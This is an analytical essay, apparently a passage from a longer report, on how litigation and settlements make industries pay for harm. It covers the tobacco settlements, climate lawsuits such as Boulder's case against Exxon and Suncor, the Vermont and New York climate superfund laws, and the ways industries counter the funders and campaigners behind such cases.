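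The agreement banned billboards, cartoon characters and most branded merchandise. It also closed the industry's main lobbying organization, the Tobacco Institute. Other marketing remained legal, including magazine advertisements, signs outside shops and the Marlboro cowboy, according to a summary by the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids.

The marketing limits probably reduced smoking less than the price rise did. Outdoor and transit advertising made up only 6.3 percent of the industry's marketing budget in 1996, and Cutler and colleagues assumed that restricting it would have no effect on smoking. After the settlement, the companies moved marketing money into discounts. Allowances and price cuts for retailers rose from $3.4 billion in 1998 to $10.6 billion in 2005, adjusted for inflation.

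### Smokers paid the bill

*The Tobacco Deal* (Bulow and Klemperer, 1998) estimated that the failed national deal would have raised about $13 billion a year for governments while costing the companies only about $1 billion a year in profit. We can check this with the paper's figures for 1997, when Americans bought 23.9 billion packs at an average of $1.90 and the companies made 33 cents on each. The results below assume a price elasticity of −0.4 and that the companies pass on the whole charge.

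| | 62 cents a pack (1997 deal) | 40 cents a pack (final settlements) |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in the retail price | 33% | 21% |
| Fall in sales | 13% | 8% |
| Yearly payments | $12.9 billion | $8.8 billion |
| Yearly profit the companies lose | $1.0 billion | $0.7 billion |

On these numbers, the final settlements cost the companies about 8 percent of their 1997 profit of $7.9 billion.

The companies passed on the whole charge, raising prices by 45 cents a pack immediately after the November 1998 settlement. Payments to the 46 states came to 32 cents a pack in 2000, the four earlier settlements added about 7 cents, and lawyers' fees and a new anti-smoking foundation added about 3 cents, for a total of about 42 cents. Pass-through was therefore about 107 percent (45 ÷ 42). The true figure may be higher, because wholesale prices had already risen by 16 cents earlier in 1998, partly to cover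 the first four states. By comparison, *Exploring Impacts of Taxes and Hospitality Bans on Cigarette Prices* found that a $1 cigarette tax raised shop prices by about 90 cents between 2001 and 2011.

Bulow and Klemperer argue that the settlement helped the companies raise prices together. A company that raises its price alone loses customers to its rivals, but all the large companies faced a similar charge per pack, and the new state laws limited competition from companies outside the settlement. The later discounts offset some of the increase, so long-run pass-through was probably lower than in 1999.

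The design is almost the opposite of a fine. Some campaigners wanted a lump sum for past misconduct, to hurt the industry as much as possible, but that would have left cigarette prices roughly unchanged.

Cutler and colleagues, who had worked for Massachusetts as expert witnesses, expected smoking to eventually fall by 11 to 13 percent, mostly because of higher prices. Cigarette sales fell by about 6.5 percent in 1999, a little less than they had predicted from the price rise alone. They estimated that the longer lives of Massachusetts residents would be worth around $60 billion by 2025, against $4 billion in payments to the state and only $0.1 billion in Medicaid savings. The $60 billion estimate depends heavily on the value they put on a year of life and on their view that smokers don't properly weigh the risks. Even if the estimate is ten times too high, the health gain would be larger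 than the payments.

Bloomberg Law's *Why Social Media Litigation Will Change the Game* (2026) argues that the most important effect of the tobacco litigation was cultural. That is plausible but hard to test, because attitudes to smoking had been changing for decades.

### What the states did with the money

The agreement doesn't restrict how states spend the money. By 2007 they had received $61 billion and spent less than 8 percent of it on efforts against smoking, ABA Journal reports. Viscusi and Hersch give a lower figure of 3.5 percent for 2000 to 2005, which includes money that states borrowed against future payments. Almost a third went to health programs of all kinds. Much of the rest covered shortfalls in state budgets. Virginia helped pay for seats at a car racing track, and North Carolina built a tobacco warehouse.

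The most serious loss from the McCain bill's failure was the $2.5 billion a year it would have reserved for preventing smoking. It is less clear how much further that money would have reduced smoking. Mississippi spent $62 million from its own settlement on a pilot program, and teenage smoking there fell by 40 percent between 1997 and 2003. But smoking among high school students fell by about as much nationwide in those years, according to the federal survey.

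The settlement also gave states a reason to want cigarette companies to stay in business. Several states sold bonds to be repaid from future tobacco payments, raising $16 billion by 2005. In 2003 an Illinois court ordered Philip Morris to pay $10.2 billion to smokers of "light" cigarettes and to post a $12 billion bond if it wanted to appeal. Investors worried that the company couldn't make its next payment to the states, and the tobacco bonds lost a fifth of their value. California canceled a bond sale, and New York sold bonds only after promising to cover any shortfall itself. The Illinois Supreme Court later overturned the verdict.

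This conflict of interest is real but easy to exaggerate. In 2003 settlement payments were less than 1 percent of revenue in every state except Mississippi, and an ordinary cigarette tax gives a government the same reason to want cigarette sales. Many states have raised tobacco taxes since 1998 even though fewer sales mean smaller payments.

A deeper objection is that a few attorneys general and companies had created a national tax that no legislature voted for. Alabama refused to sue, partly for this reason. Its deputy attorney general, William Pryor, wrote that if the state wanted to raise tobacco taxes, its legislature should do so. Alabama joined the settlement anyway, and its share of the money was slightly larger than its share of smoking-related medical costs. Jeremy Bulow told the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2007) that politicians preferred announcing a settlement with the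 "death dealers of tobacco" to announcing a tax increase on smokers. The objection is strong in principle, but the states went to court partly because the industry had influence over legislatures.

### Truth Initiative

The only settlement money that had to be spent on prevention was the funding for a new foundation, Truth Initiative. The companies agreed to give it $250 million over ten years and to put $1.45 billion into a public education fund. Together, these amounts are less than 1 percent of what the companies promised the states. Attorneys general, governors and state legislators appoint six of the foundation's 11 board members, and those six choose the rest.

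The agreement bars advertisements paid for by the education fund from vilifying the companies. The foundation's "truth" campaign, which began in 2000, came close to doing so by telling teenagers how the industry had manipulated people like them. The cigarette maker Lorillard sued the foundation over the advertisements and lost in 2006.

Matthew Farrelly and colleagues compared places where teenagers had more or fewer chances to see the campaign. They estimated in 2005 that it explained about 22 percent of the fall in teenage smoking between 1999 and 2002, or roughly 300,000 fewer young smokers. The foundation paid for the study, and teenagers in the heavily covered places may have differed in other ways. But this evidence is better than the evidence for most of the policies that foundations paid for directly. The money for the campaign came from the companies, or more accurately from their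 customers.

### The federal racketeering case

The US government sued the companies for racketeering in 1999, seeking $280 billion of their past profits. An appeals court ruled out that remedy in February 2005, during the trial. The government then asked for a program to help smokers quit, but cut its request from $130 billion to $10 billion just before the trial ended. Six health groups, including the American Cancer Society and the political arm of the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, got permission to intervene and argue for stronger remedies.

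They won some of what they asked for. In 2006, Judge Gladys Kessler ruled against the companies, banned terms such as "light" and "low tar", and ordered the companies to publish corrections of their past claims. She concluded that the appeals court's ruling prevented her from ordering the program for smokers. Higher courts left most of her decision standing, but the two sides then argued for years about the wording of the corrections, which first appeared in newspapers and on television in November 2017.

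This case produced the most thorough judgment about the industry's conduct but very little money. The health groups' lawyers probably made the corrections tougher and harder to abandon. It would be difficult to show that corrections published 11 years late caused many people to quit smoking.

### Canada's settlement and companies that couldn't pay

Canadian provinces passed laws that let them sue for the cost of treating smokers, and their claims eventually totaled more than C$500 billion. Quebec smokers brought their own class actions in 1998, one of them led by a nonprofit health group. In March 2019, Quebec's court of appeal upheld an award of more than C$13 billion to the smokers. Within weeks, Canada's three big cigarette companies sought protection from their creditors.

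The companies were judgment-proof, meaning they could not pay the damages they might owe. They then negotiated for six years while continuing to sell cigarettes. In March 2025, an Ontario judge approved a C$32.5 billion settlement, about 6 percent of what the provinces had claimed.

| Who receives the money | Approximate amount |
|---|---|
| Provinces and territories | C$24.7 billion |
| Quebec smokers and their families | C$4.1 billion |
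| Sick smokers in the rest of Canada | C$2.5 billion |
| A new foundation for tobacco-related disease | C$1 billion |

Some smokers and their families will receive money directly, which the American state settlements never provided. The companies paid about C$12.5 billion upfront and owe the rest out of future profits, so the provinces, like the American states, now depend on people continuing to buy cigarettes. The Canadian Cancer Society objected that the settlement did almost nothing to reduce smoking, since the foundation is meant to improve diagnosis and treatment. The companies' foreign parents, including British American Tobacco and Philip Morris International, also won a release from the claims.

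Governments elsewhere may try similar cases. ASH, an American campaign group, says that in 2025 it helped persuade members of the tobacco treaty to strengthen the role of liability in making the industry pay for harm.

### Paying to defend a law

Donors played a much larger part in lawsuits that the industry filed. In 2010 Philip Morris International used an investment treaty between Switzerland and Uruguay to challenge two Uruguayan rules. One required health warnings to cover 80 percent of each pack, up from 50 percent, and the other allowed only one version of each brand, so a company couldn't sell a "gold" or "blue" version that looked less harmful. The company's yearly sales were larger than Uruguay's economy, and the government at first considered softening the rules. Bloomberg Philanthropies then offered to help pay for the defense through the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids.

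In July 2016 the arbitrators rejected all of Philip Morris's claims. Uruguay had spent about $10.3 million on the case and Philip Morris about $16.9 million. The arbitrators ordered the company to pay $7 million of Uruguay's costs, which left Uruguay to pay about $3.3 million.

A rough calculation suggests this was good value. Uruguay has about half a million smokers. By the method Lyle and Hendrie used for India, changing from weak to very strong warnings there would avert about 26,000 deaths (500,000 × 0.16 × 0.325). If the rules in dispute accounted for a tenth of those, and good lawyers raised the chance of keeping the rules by 20 percentage points, the defense averted 520 deaths at about $6,300 each. The best malaria charities spend close to that per death averted. The estimate leaves out the benefit to other countries, which could now cite the award when a company threatened them.

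In March 2015, before the award, the Bloomberg and Gates foundations created a $4 million fund to help poorer countries defend tobacco laws against trade and investment claims. The fund was less than half the cost of Uruguay's case and about 1 percent of Bloomberg's later four-year commitment to tobacco control. So it could pay for advice to many governments, but not for several full defenses at once.

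The fund may help most where no lawsuit is ever filed. New Zealand announced in 2013 that it would wait for the outcome of a legal challenge to Australia's plain cigarette packs before introducing its own, and its parliament didn't pass the law until 2016. If a rich country will delay a law for three years because of a possible lawsuit, a poor one may drop it altogether. An offer of free lawyers could change that decision at little cost. Nobody can count the laws the fund has saved this way, because governments rarely announce that they were about to drop one.

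## Climate lawsuits and laws that bill oil companies

Since 2017, American cities, counties and states have tried to make oil companies pay for climate damage, much as the states made cigarette makers pay for smoking. Most have sued under state law. They claim the companies deceived the public about climate change and created a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with a right common to the public. Vermont and New York have also passed climate superfund laws, under which the state bills large past emitters for a share of its climate costs without having to prove fault.

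Neither the lawsuits nor the laws have made an American oil company pay damages. None of the lawsuits has gone to trial, according to the environmental law blog Legal Planet. New York had not sent any bills when a federal judge ruled against its law in August 2026. The nearest thing to a payment is a court order reported by Rodriguez (2025) in *2nd Circ. Says Exxon Must Pay Atty Fees For 'Absurd' Args*. An appeals court told Exxon and other oil companies to pay New York City's attorney fees because they had made "absurd" arguments about which court should hear the city's case.

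### Grants on top of contingency fees

Sher Edling, a small San Francisco law firm founded in 2016, represents many of the governments suing oil companies. It filed its first climate suits in July 2017 for two California counties and the city of Imperial Beach, and its later clients include Baltimore, Honolulu and Rhode Island. Some of its money comes from the Collective Action Fund, which pools donations for climate lawsuits. The fund started at the Resources Legacy Fund, a California nonprofit, and later moved to the New Venture Fund, a Washington nonprofit that runs projects for many donors. The MacArthur Foundation, Rockefeller charities and the Children's Investment Fund Foundation, a London charity, have also supported climate litigation.

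Most published funding totals come from opponents of the lawsuits, who compile them from nonprofits' tax returns. By their count, the Resources Legacy Fund paid Sher Edling a little over $5 million between 2017 and 2020, and the New Venture Fund paid it about the same amount over the next two years.

A nonprofit's tax return is good evidence of what it paid a law firm, because the return lists the payment. It is weaker evidence of what a particular foundation gave for lawsuits, because the New Venture Fund has many unrelated projects and a grant to it could be for any of them. The foundation's own grant records are a better guide to the purpose. It is also easy to count some money twice. If a foundation gives the Collective Action Fund $3 million and the fund passes $2.5 million of it to Sher Edling, adding the two grants gives $5.5 million, though the lawyers received only $2.5 million.

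Even $10 million, spread over six years and about 20 cases, comes to roughly $83,000 per case per year, less than the salary of one junior lawyer at a large firm. So the grants probably cover only a fraction of the litigation's cost.

Like the tobacco lawyers, Sher Edling works for contingency fees, but donors have taken on some of its risk. Suppose a $1 billion climate claim has a 2 percent chance of success and the lawyers would receive 20 percent of the award. Their expected fee is $4 million. If the case would cost $6 million over ten years, a firm paying the full cost would turn it down. With a $3 million grant, the firm would risk only $3 million of its own money, and the case would be worth bringing.

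If that case succeeds, the firm earns $200 million and the donors get nothing back. Critics could reasonably object that charities are subsidizing a private firm's profits. A donor could address this by requiring the firm to repay the grant out of any fee it wins.

Donors can't take credit for every case, since some lawyers were willing to sue without their money. San Francisco and Oakland filed their 2017 suits with Hagens Berman, a private firm working on contingency. But a federal judge dismissed those suits the next year, and Sher Edling later took over. The grants may have mattered most in keeping lawyers working through years of delay, when a firm without outside money might have given up. Donations also helped in Boulder, Colorado, where the most important case began, by funding EarthRights International, a nonprofit that was among the city's lawyers.

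### Boulder against Exxon and Suncor

In April 2018, the city and county of Boulder sued ExxonMobil and three companies in the Canadian oil group Suncor. They want money for past and future costs of heat waves, wildfires, droughts and floods. Their claims include nuisance, trespass and violation of Colorado's consumer protection law. Three years after they sued, the Marshall Fire destroyed about 1,000 structures in the area. It was the costliest fire in Colorado's history, according to *Big Oil And Boulder, Colorado Face Off At US Supreme Court* (Drugmand, 2026).

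The companies first tried to move the case to federal court and failed. In May 2025 Colorado's supreme court ruled five to two that the case could go ahead, without deciding whether the companies were liable. In February 2026 the US Supreme Court agreed to hear the companies' appeal.

The oil companies mainly argue that federal law preempts these state-law claims. Greenhouse gases mix throughout the atmosphere, so nobody can trace a hot day in Boulder to fuel burned in Colorado, and an award would make the companies pay for emissions in every other state and country. Federal judges used to settle pollution disputes between states under federal common law, which they developed themselves. In 2011, the Supreme Court held in *American Electric Power v. Connecticut* that the Clean Air Act had displaced federal common law for greenhouse gases. The companies argue that state law can't fill the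 gap. They also argue that a large enough award would control emissions as a regulation does, and that the Constitution doesn't let one state regulate conduct beyond its borders.

Alejandro Camacho, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), argues in Legal Planet that the replies to the companies' case are much stronger than the case itself. Clauses in the Clean Air Act preserve state law, and the 2011 ruling left open whether state claims could continue. In *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee*, the Court upheld punitive damages under state law against a nuclear company, even though federal regulators were responsible for nuclear safety. Camacho also argues that an award of damages isn't regulation, because it sets no standard for anyone outside the case.

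He is less convincing on *Ouellette*, a case about water pollution that crossed a state line. The Court ruled that people harmed by the pollution couldn't use their own state's nuisance law against a polluter in another state, but could still sue under the law of the polluter's state. That rule works for a factory in one state, but it is hard to see how Boulder could apply it to fuel that people burned all over the world.

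Boulder's lawyer, Kevin Russell, told the justices that the case "is not about emissions" but about deception and the companies that produced the fuel. States have always been able to punish deception, so this may be the safest way to avoid preemption. But it could also reduce the damages, because the companies would arguably owe only for the emissions their deception caused. If, for example, Exxon's products had done $100 million of damage in Boulder and the deception had accounted for 5 percent of its sales, Exxon would owe $5 million. Callahan and Mankin's method estimates the damage from all of a company's emissions, so Boulder would need separate evidence of how much extra fuel the companies sold because of the deception.

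### The argument of October 5, 2026

Eight justices heard the case, because Samuel Alito, who owns oil stocks, withdrew a week earlier. Several seemed unimpressed by the companies' broadest theory. Elena Kagan asked what text and precedent supported it. Chief Justice John Roberts pointed out that people can often sue in their own state over harm from conduct in another. Brett Kavanaugh was more sympathetic to the companies and suggested that Boulder faced a "wall of precedents" on pollution between states.

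The justices also asked whether they could hear the case yet. Federal law generally lets them review state court decisions only once they are final, and Boulder's case has barely started. Clarence Thomas raised this with both sides. Kannon Shanmugam, the lawyer for the oil companies, acknowledged that the companies' only injury so far was having to keep paying legal fees.

*The Supreme Court Splinters in an Important Climate Case* (Ford, 2026) called the outcome an open question. The Court's docket, *No. 25-170* (U.S. Supreme Court, 2025), listed no decision by late November.

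According to *Supreme Court Weighs Landmark Climate Deception Case Against Oil Companies* (Kusnetz, 2026), the ruling could affect more than two dozen similar claims. Camacho describes most of the possible outcomes below.

| Outcome | Boulder's case | Similar cases |
|---|---|---|
| The Court decides it can't hear the case yet | Continues in Colorado | Continue, with lower courts still divided |
| A 4–4 tie | Continues in Colorado | Continue, with no national precedent |
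| Federal law blocks all such claims | Ends | Nearly all end |
| Colorado can't apply its law to emissions elsewhere | Deception claims survive | Plaintiffs concentrate on deception |
| Boulder wins on the Clean Air Act, but the Court leaves the foreign policy argument open | Continues in Colorado | Companies can still raise foreign policy |
| Boulder wins on every question | Moves to discovery and perhaps a trial | Companies lose their main defense |

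Four of these six outcomes would help Boulder, but they aren't equally likely, so the count is a poor guide to Boulder's chances. Even a complete victory would only let the case proceed. Boulder would still have to prove deception, show that the deception caused damage, and get through years of appeals.

The risk to donors is also concentrated, because one broad ruling could end nearly all of the two dozen cases at once. Other courts have already disagreed with Colorado's. A federal appeals court rejected New York City's claims for climate damages in 2021, and Maryland's highest court upheld the dismissal of several local governments' suits in 2026, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America v. Moore*. Republicans in Congress have also introduced bills to protect oil companies from such suits.

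The states are much less united against the oil companies than they were against the tobacco companies, with which all 50 eventually settled. In the Boulder case, 26 states filed a brief for the oil companies and 19 filed one for Boulder, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Suncor Energy (U.S.A.) Inc. v. County Commissioners of Boulder County*. The Trump administration also supports the companies. A national settlement like the tobacco one is hard to imagine while more than half the states side with the industry.

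The result could affect other industries. A trade association for wireless companies filed a brief for the oil companies, and two gun-control groups supported Boulder. Camacho warns that companies could use a broad ruling as a model for arguing that state courts can't deal with other harms that spread across borders.

### How Vermont and New York calculate a bill

A superfund law avoids some of the hardest parts of a lawsuit. The state doesn't need to prove that a company lied or was careless, and officials, rather than a jury, calculate how much it owes. Georgetown Law's *The Pending Fate of Climate Superfund Statutes* traces the idea to the federal law on toxic waste sites, which makes companies pay to clean up their old pollution.

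Vermont passed its law in May 2024 and New York followed in December. Both laws apply to companies that extracted fossil fuels or refined crude oil and were responsible for more than a billion tonnes of greenhouse gases during the period the law covers. A barrel of oil produces about 0.43 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so an oil company reaches a billion tonnes by producing around 255,000 barrels a day for 25 years. Production anywhere in the world counts, but New York exempts companies with too little connection to the state.

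| | Vermont | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions covered | 1995–2024 | 2000–2024 |
| Total to recover | The billed companies' share of climate costs that the state calculates | $75 billion over 25 years |
| Each company's share | Its part of worldwide fossil fuel emissions | Its part of the emissions of all billed companies |
| Use of the money | Adaptation, such as better drainage, sewage plants and roads | Infrastructure and other adaptation projects |

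The main uses in Vermont come from WTOP's *Vermont defends its landmark climate superfund law against Trump administration lawsuit* (2026).

In New York, the calculation is:

company's bill = $75 billion × company's emissions ÷ emissions of all billed companies

A hypothetical company that has produced about 3 million barrels of oil a day since 2000 would be responsible for about 12 billion tonnes of emissions. If all the billed companies account for 300 billion tonnes, its share would be 4 percent and its bill would be $3 billion. Spread evenly over 25 years, the bill would be $120 million a year, or 0.4 percent of the company's profit if it earns $30 billion a year.

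A company's bill depends on which other companies are on the list. If New York had to drop foreign producers responsible for 100 billion tonnes, it would still collect $75 billion, so the same company's share would rise to 6 percent and its bill to $4.5 billion.

Vermont instead bills each company for its share of world emissions. Suppose the same company was responsible for 14 billion tonnes over Vermont's longer period, out of a world total of 1,000 billion, and Vermont put its climate costs at $5 billion. The company would owe 1.4 percent of that, or $70 million. If Vermont can't bill a foreign producer, the other companies' bills stay the same and Vermont's taxpayers cover the gap. This seems fairer to the companies, since none of them pays for a rival's emissions, but it raises less money.

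Under either law, an oil company's shareholders would probably pay nearly all of the bill. Tobacco companies passed on the cost of their settlement because they owed more for every extra pack they sold. An oil company's bill would depend on what it produced years ago, so selling another barrel now would add nothing to it. If the company raised its prices, it would lose customers to rivals with smaller bills or none. But some current shareholders bought their shares recently and never received the profits from the earlier production.

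Like any payment for past damage, these charges would do little to reduce emissions, though a company might produce less in future if it expected more laws covering later years. The laws would reduce harm mainly through what states spend the money on, such as drains that prevent floods. The industry would therefore pay for protection that grants might otherwise fund, on a scale no foundation could match. New York's $75 billion is at least four times what all donors gave in 2024 to limit climate change worldwide.

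### Two rulings against New York

West Virginia, 21 other states, business groups and a coal producer challenged New York's law in February 2025. On August 31, 2026, Judge Brenda Sannes ruled that the Clean Air Act preempts the law. She relied on the appeals court's 2021 decision against New York City and saw "very little daylight" between the city's claims and the state's law (Drugmand, 2026, *Court Deals A Blow To New York's Climate Superfund Law*). She also held that New York can't bill foreign producers, because climate change abroad is a matter for the federal government's foreign policy.

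New York had argued that it was seeking compensation and wasn't regulating anyone. This was a good point economically, because a charge for old emissions barely affects new ones. Sannes rejected the distinction, reasoning that having to pay compensation can itself influence how companies behave. Supporters of such laws can therefore weaken their legal case by arguing that a bill will discourage future pollution, because this makes it look more like regulation, which the Clean Air Act leaves mostly to the federal government.

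*Federal Court Strikes Down New York’s Climate Superfund Act*, an analysis by the law firm Pillsbury on Gravel2Gavel, suggests that a state law may be struck down if it charges companies based on what they did outside the state, even if the money is spent within it. The same problem could affect the proposed superfund for AI.

A second federal judge reached much the same conclusion on September 23 in a separate case brought by the Trump administration, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *United States v. New York*. In February 2026, the Environmental Protection Agency withdrew its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public, which weakened the claim that it was already regulating them. This gave the states an argument that looked promising, but both judges held that the withdrawal made no difference. Sannes agreed that what mattered was Congress's decision to let the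 agency choose whether to regulate, according to the database's *West Virginia v. James*.

New York appealed both rulings on October 23. Vermont's law is still in force, but business groups and the federal government are challenging it. A judge heard arguments on March 30, and the Climate Litigation Database's *United States v. Vermont* listed no ruling by late November. Vermont is in the same federal appeals circuit as New York, so the judge must also follow the 2021 decision unless she finds that it doesn't apply to a law passed by a legislature.

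Two nonprofits, the Conservation Law Foundation and a Vermont organic farming association, have joined the federal case to help defend the law. Donors could support this work, much as Bloomberg helped pay for Uruguay's defense against Philip Morris. The money might be well spent if the Supreme Court sides with Boulder, because that would undermine part of the reasoning in the New York rulings, but a broad win for the oil companies would leave little to defend.

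The uncertainty may already have discouraged other states. Lawmakers in 11 more states had introduced similar bills by September 2026, and all had failed except New Jersey's, which had stalled. Maine and Maryland settled for laws that require officials to study the cost of climate change.

### Lawsuits and share prices

Lawsuits can hurt a company before any court orders it to pay. Economists test for this with an event study, which compares the change in a company's share price around the day of some news with the change they would expect from the rest of the market's movement. If the shares fall 1.6 percent on a day when their usual relationship to the market implies a fall of 1 percent, the remaining 0.6 percentage points might be due to the news.

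Misato Sato and colleagues at the London School of Economics used this method in *Impacts of climate litigation on firm value* (2023). They examined 108 climate lawsuits between 2005 and 2021 against 98 companies listed in the United States and Europe. A new lawsuit or an unfavorable decision cut a company's value by an average of 0.41 percent. For the big fossil fuel and cement producers in Heede's database, the cut was 0.57 percent after a new lawsuit and 1.5 percent after an unfavorable decision.

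For a company worth $400 billion, a fall of 0.57 percent is about $2.3 billion, hundreds of times what Sher Edling is known to have received in grants. But oil shares often move by more than that on an ordinary day, so the effect only shows up in an average over many cases, and the study can't show how long it lasts. Investors may also be reacting to expected legal bills or bad publicity, without expecting the company ever to pay damages.

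It is also unclear what good the loss does. The $2.3 billion doesn't go to flooded towns. A lower share price can make it more expensive for a company to raise money for new oil fields, but large oil companies fund most of their projects from their own earnings. The study is reasonable evidence that investors take climate lawsuits seriously, but much weaker evidence that the lawsuits reduce emissions.

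A trial might have a larger indirect effect, because discovery would come first and could expose secret documents, as it did in the tobacco cases. Boulder's case hasn't reached discovery after more than eight years, which helps explain why the companies are so keen to end it now.

### The Peruvian farmer who sued RWE

The best-known case abroad began in 2015, when Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a farmer and mountain guide, sued the German power company RWE. He lives in Huaraz, a Peruvian city below a lake that has grown as a glacier melts. He feared that ice or rock would fall into the lake and send a flood through his home. His lawyers used Heede's data to calculate that RWE was responsible for 0.47 percent of the world's industrial greenhouse gas emissions, and he asked the company to pay that share of the cost of protecting the city. His claim was for about €17,000, which implies a total cost of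 around €3.6 million.

Germanwatch, an environmental group, supported him, and a German foundation covered the legal costs. A court in Essen dismissed the claim in 2016, but the appeals court in Hamm agreed to hear evidence. Its judges and experts traveled to Peru in 2022 to inspect the lake and the house.

In May 2025, the Hamm court ruled against Lliuya because its experts put the chance of a flood reaching his house within 30 years at only about 1 percent, and it did not allow a further appeal. But the judges rejected RWE's argument that a company can never be liable for climate harm on the other side of the world. They said a large emitter could, in principle, have to help pay for protection before any damage occurs, in proportion to its share of emissions.

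Donors paid for almost ten years of litigation over a claim smaller than the price of a new car, and RWE didn't have to pay Lliuya anything. But an appeals court accepted the principle, which may help someone who faces a more immediate danger. Other German courts don't have to follow the ruling, and American courts have even less reason to. A later plaintiff would still have to prove a serious threat to a particular property, which Lliuya failed to do even though he lived below a swollen glacial lake.

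## How industries fight the funders and campaigners

Oil companies have fought climate suits mainly in court, but industries also pay for their own science, ask legislatures to block lawsuits, and target donors and campaign groups. They have good financial reasons to. If a campaign creates a 5 percent chance that a company will have to pay $1 billion, the company can sensibly spend up to $50 million to remove that risk, even if the campaign costs only $1 million. A funder who budgets only for the campaign will be unprepared for the industry's response.

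### Research that the industry pays for

In December 1953 the heads of several American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York to discuss the evidence against smoking. *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) reports that they decided to ask for more research rather than fight the findings directly. Within weeks they had set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, which later became the Council for Tobacco Research. The council gave scientists roughly $300 million over four decades, equal to two weeks of the industry's profits at 1997 levels.

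Much of this research was respectable work on how cancer develops, which is partly why the method worked. Whatever the studies found about cigarettes, the companies could point to any open question about cancer as a reason to wait. Lawyers picked some projects because the results might help in court. The council closed under the Master Settlement Agreement.

Philip Morris International created the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World in 2017 and promised it about $80 million a year for 12 years. The foundation is now called Global Action to End Smoking and funds the kidney project in Chicago. According to Expose Tobacco's *Global Action to End Smoking Tax Return Suggests Business as Usual* (2025), the company made a final gift of $140 million in 2023, and the foundation paid out $19.5 million in 47 grants the next year. At that rate the gift would last about seven years. Groups in rich countries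 received 77 percent of the grant money. Several grantees study or promote quitting smoking with e-cigarettes and heated tobacco, both of which Philip Morris sells.

Expose Tobacco isn't neutral either, since the watchdog behind it, STOP, is funded by Bloomberg's tobacco program. Bloomberg committed $20 million over three years to launch STOP in 2018. That suggests industry science costs its opponents several million dollars a year just to trace who paid for what.

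A study's funding source is a good reason to check it carefully, but doesn't make it wrong. Vapes may well help some smokers quit, whoever pays for the research. The 1964 surgeon general's report set a sensible example by rejecting two cigarette company studies for flaws in their design.

### Laws that block lawsuits

A liability shield is a law that ends a whole type of lawsuit, usually by preempting state claims. The best-known American example is a 2005 law that requires courts to dismiss most suits blaming gun makers for crimes committed with their guns, including suits already under way. New York City sued gun makers in 2000 and lost under the law in 2008. The law has an exception for companies that knowingly break rules on how they sell or market guns. Families of children killed at Sandy Hook Elementary School used that exception to win $73 million from the insurers of the gun maker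 Remington in 2022.

If broad enough, the 2026 Republican proposals to shield fossil fuel companies could cancel Vermont's superfund law and end Boulder's case, even if the Supreme Court lets the case continue. They are now less likely to pass, because Democrats take control of the House in January. If Congress does take them up, the exceptions will matter a great deal. An exception for deception, for instance, might save the part of the case that Boulder's lawyers consider safest.

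A bill to end climate lawsuits can cost donors money even if it never passes. In the earlier hypothetical $1 billion climate claim, the lawyers expected a $4 million fee and had $3 million of their own money at stake after a $3 million grant. If they see a one-in-four chance that Congress will end the case after they have spent that money, their expected fee falls to $3 million, no more than they would spend. They would then have no financial reason to take the case unless donors paid more.

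### Investigating the donors

In May 2023 Senator Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, asked the law firm Sher Edling who was funding it. James Comer, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee, joined him that September. The firm withheld its list of donors until March 2024, when it confirmed receiving about $13.7 million from two funds for its climate work. Republican staff of the two committees published their findings in *Investigation into the Funding of Sher Edling, LLP’s Lawfare* (2024).

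The staff concede that the funding is legal, but they object that donors can take a tax deduction for gifts to a charity that funds climate lawsuits and not for gifts to candidates or lobbying campaigns for a climate law. If individuals had deducted the whole $13.7 million at the top federal rate of 37 percent, the government would have given up about $5 million. The staff also object that Sher Edling, a for-profit firm, would keep about a third of any recovery while charities cover its risk. And they think decisions about national energy policy belong in legislatures.

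An unsigned exhibit from a 2024 congressional hearing, *Foreign Funded NGO at Center of Anti-Fossil Fuel Activism*, makes a related argument against the Center for Climate Integrity, a group that campaigns for such suits. It lists at least $7 million from the Children's Investment Fund Foundation to support litigation. It also describes how the center hired a lobbyist in Florida to arrange meetings between city officials and the lawyers, and how its parent organization covered fees in a suit by Hoboken, New Jersey. If a private group recruits the public plaintiff, introduces the lawyers and pays some of the fees, it is fair to ask whether the suit reflects the voters' priorities or the donors'. The exhibit also credits the center with suits that followed its events, but this evidence is weaker because the center would naturally hold events where officials were already interested.

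Defenders of the grants can reply that elected officials decide whether to sue and can drop the case, and that a judge has to accept the claim. Oil companies deduct their own legal costs as a business expense, so taxpayers help pay for both sides. The donors also don't stand to profit, since the agreements between Sher Edling and its clients give no share of the recovery to a third party. These are good answers to the objection about taxes, but not to the one about donors' influence. Sher Edling says that the grants support its climate work in general and don't finance any particular suit, but it refused to hand over the grant agreements, which might show whether donors have a say in what it does.

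The inquiry didn't stop the main donor from giving at first. The New Venture Fund sent Sher Edling $1.1 million ten days after Cruz's first letter and another $861,000 by the end of the year. The inquiry may have done more damage to Ann Carlson, a UCLA law professor who had advised the firm without pay. President Biden had nominated her to run the federal road safety agency, but the White House withdrew her nomination that same May, though she stayed on as acting head until December. It isn't clear how much the inquiry contributed to the withdrawal. But Carlson had filed four years of overdue disclosure forms only weeks before leaving the university, which made her easy to criticize.

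### Suing the campaigners

Energy Transfer, the developer of the Dakota Access oil pipeline, sued three Greenpeace organizations over the 2016 and 2017 protests in North Dakota. In March 2025 a jury found that they had incited illegal acts against the company and published false statements that hurt its reputation, and ordered them to pay about $667 million. Judge James Gion later cut the amount to $345 million. He denied Greenpeace a new trial on November 2, 2026, according to KFGO's *Judge denies Greenpeace request for new Dakota Access Pipeline trial* (2026). Greenpeace is taking the case to the state's supreme court.

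Even after the reduction, the judgment is more than Bloomberg's tobacco program spends in three years. It is also about 25 times what the two funds gave Sher Edling.

Greenpeace calls the case a SLAPP (strategic lawsuit against public participation), a suit meant to silence critics by making them pay to defend themselves. Greenpeace (2026) also describes it as an attempt to write Indigenous leaders out of the history of the protests. Its lawyers argued that the jury pool was biased because many local people had bad memories of the protests and the local economy depends on energy. Gion answered that every juror had sworn to be impartial. The worry about the jury is reasonable, but if the jury got the facts right, Greenpeace did more than express an opinion. The appeal should help settle which account is fairer.

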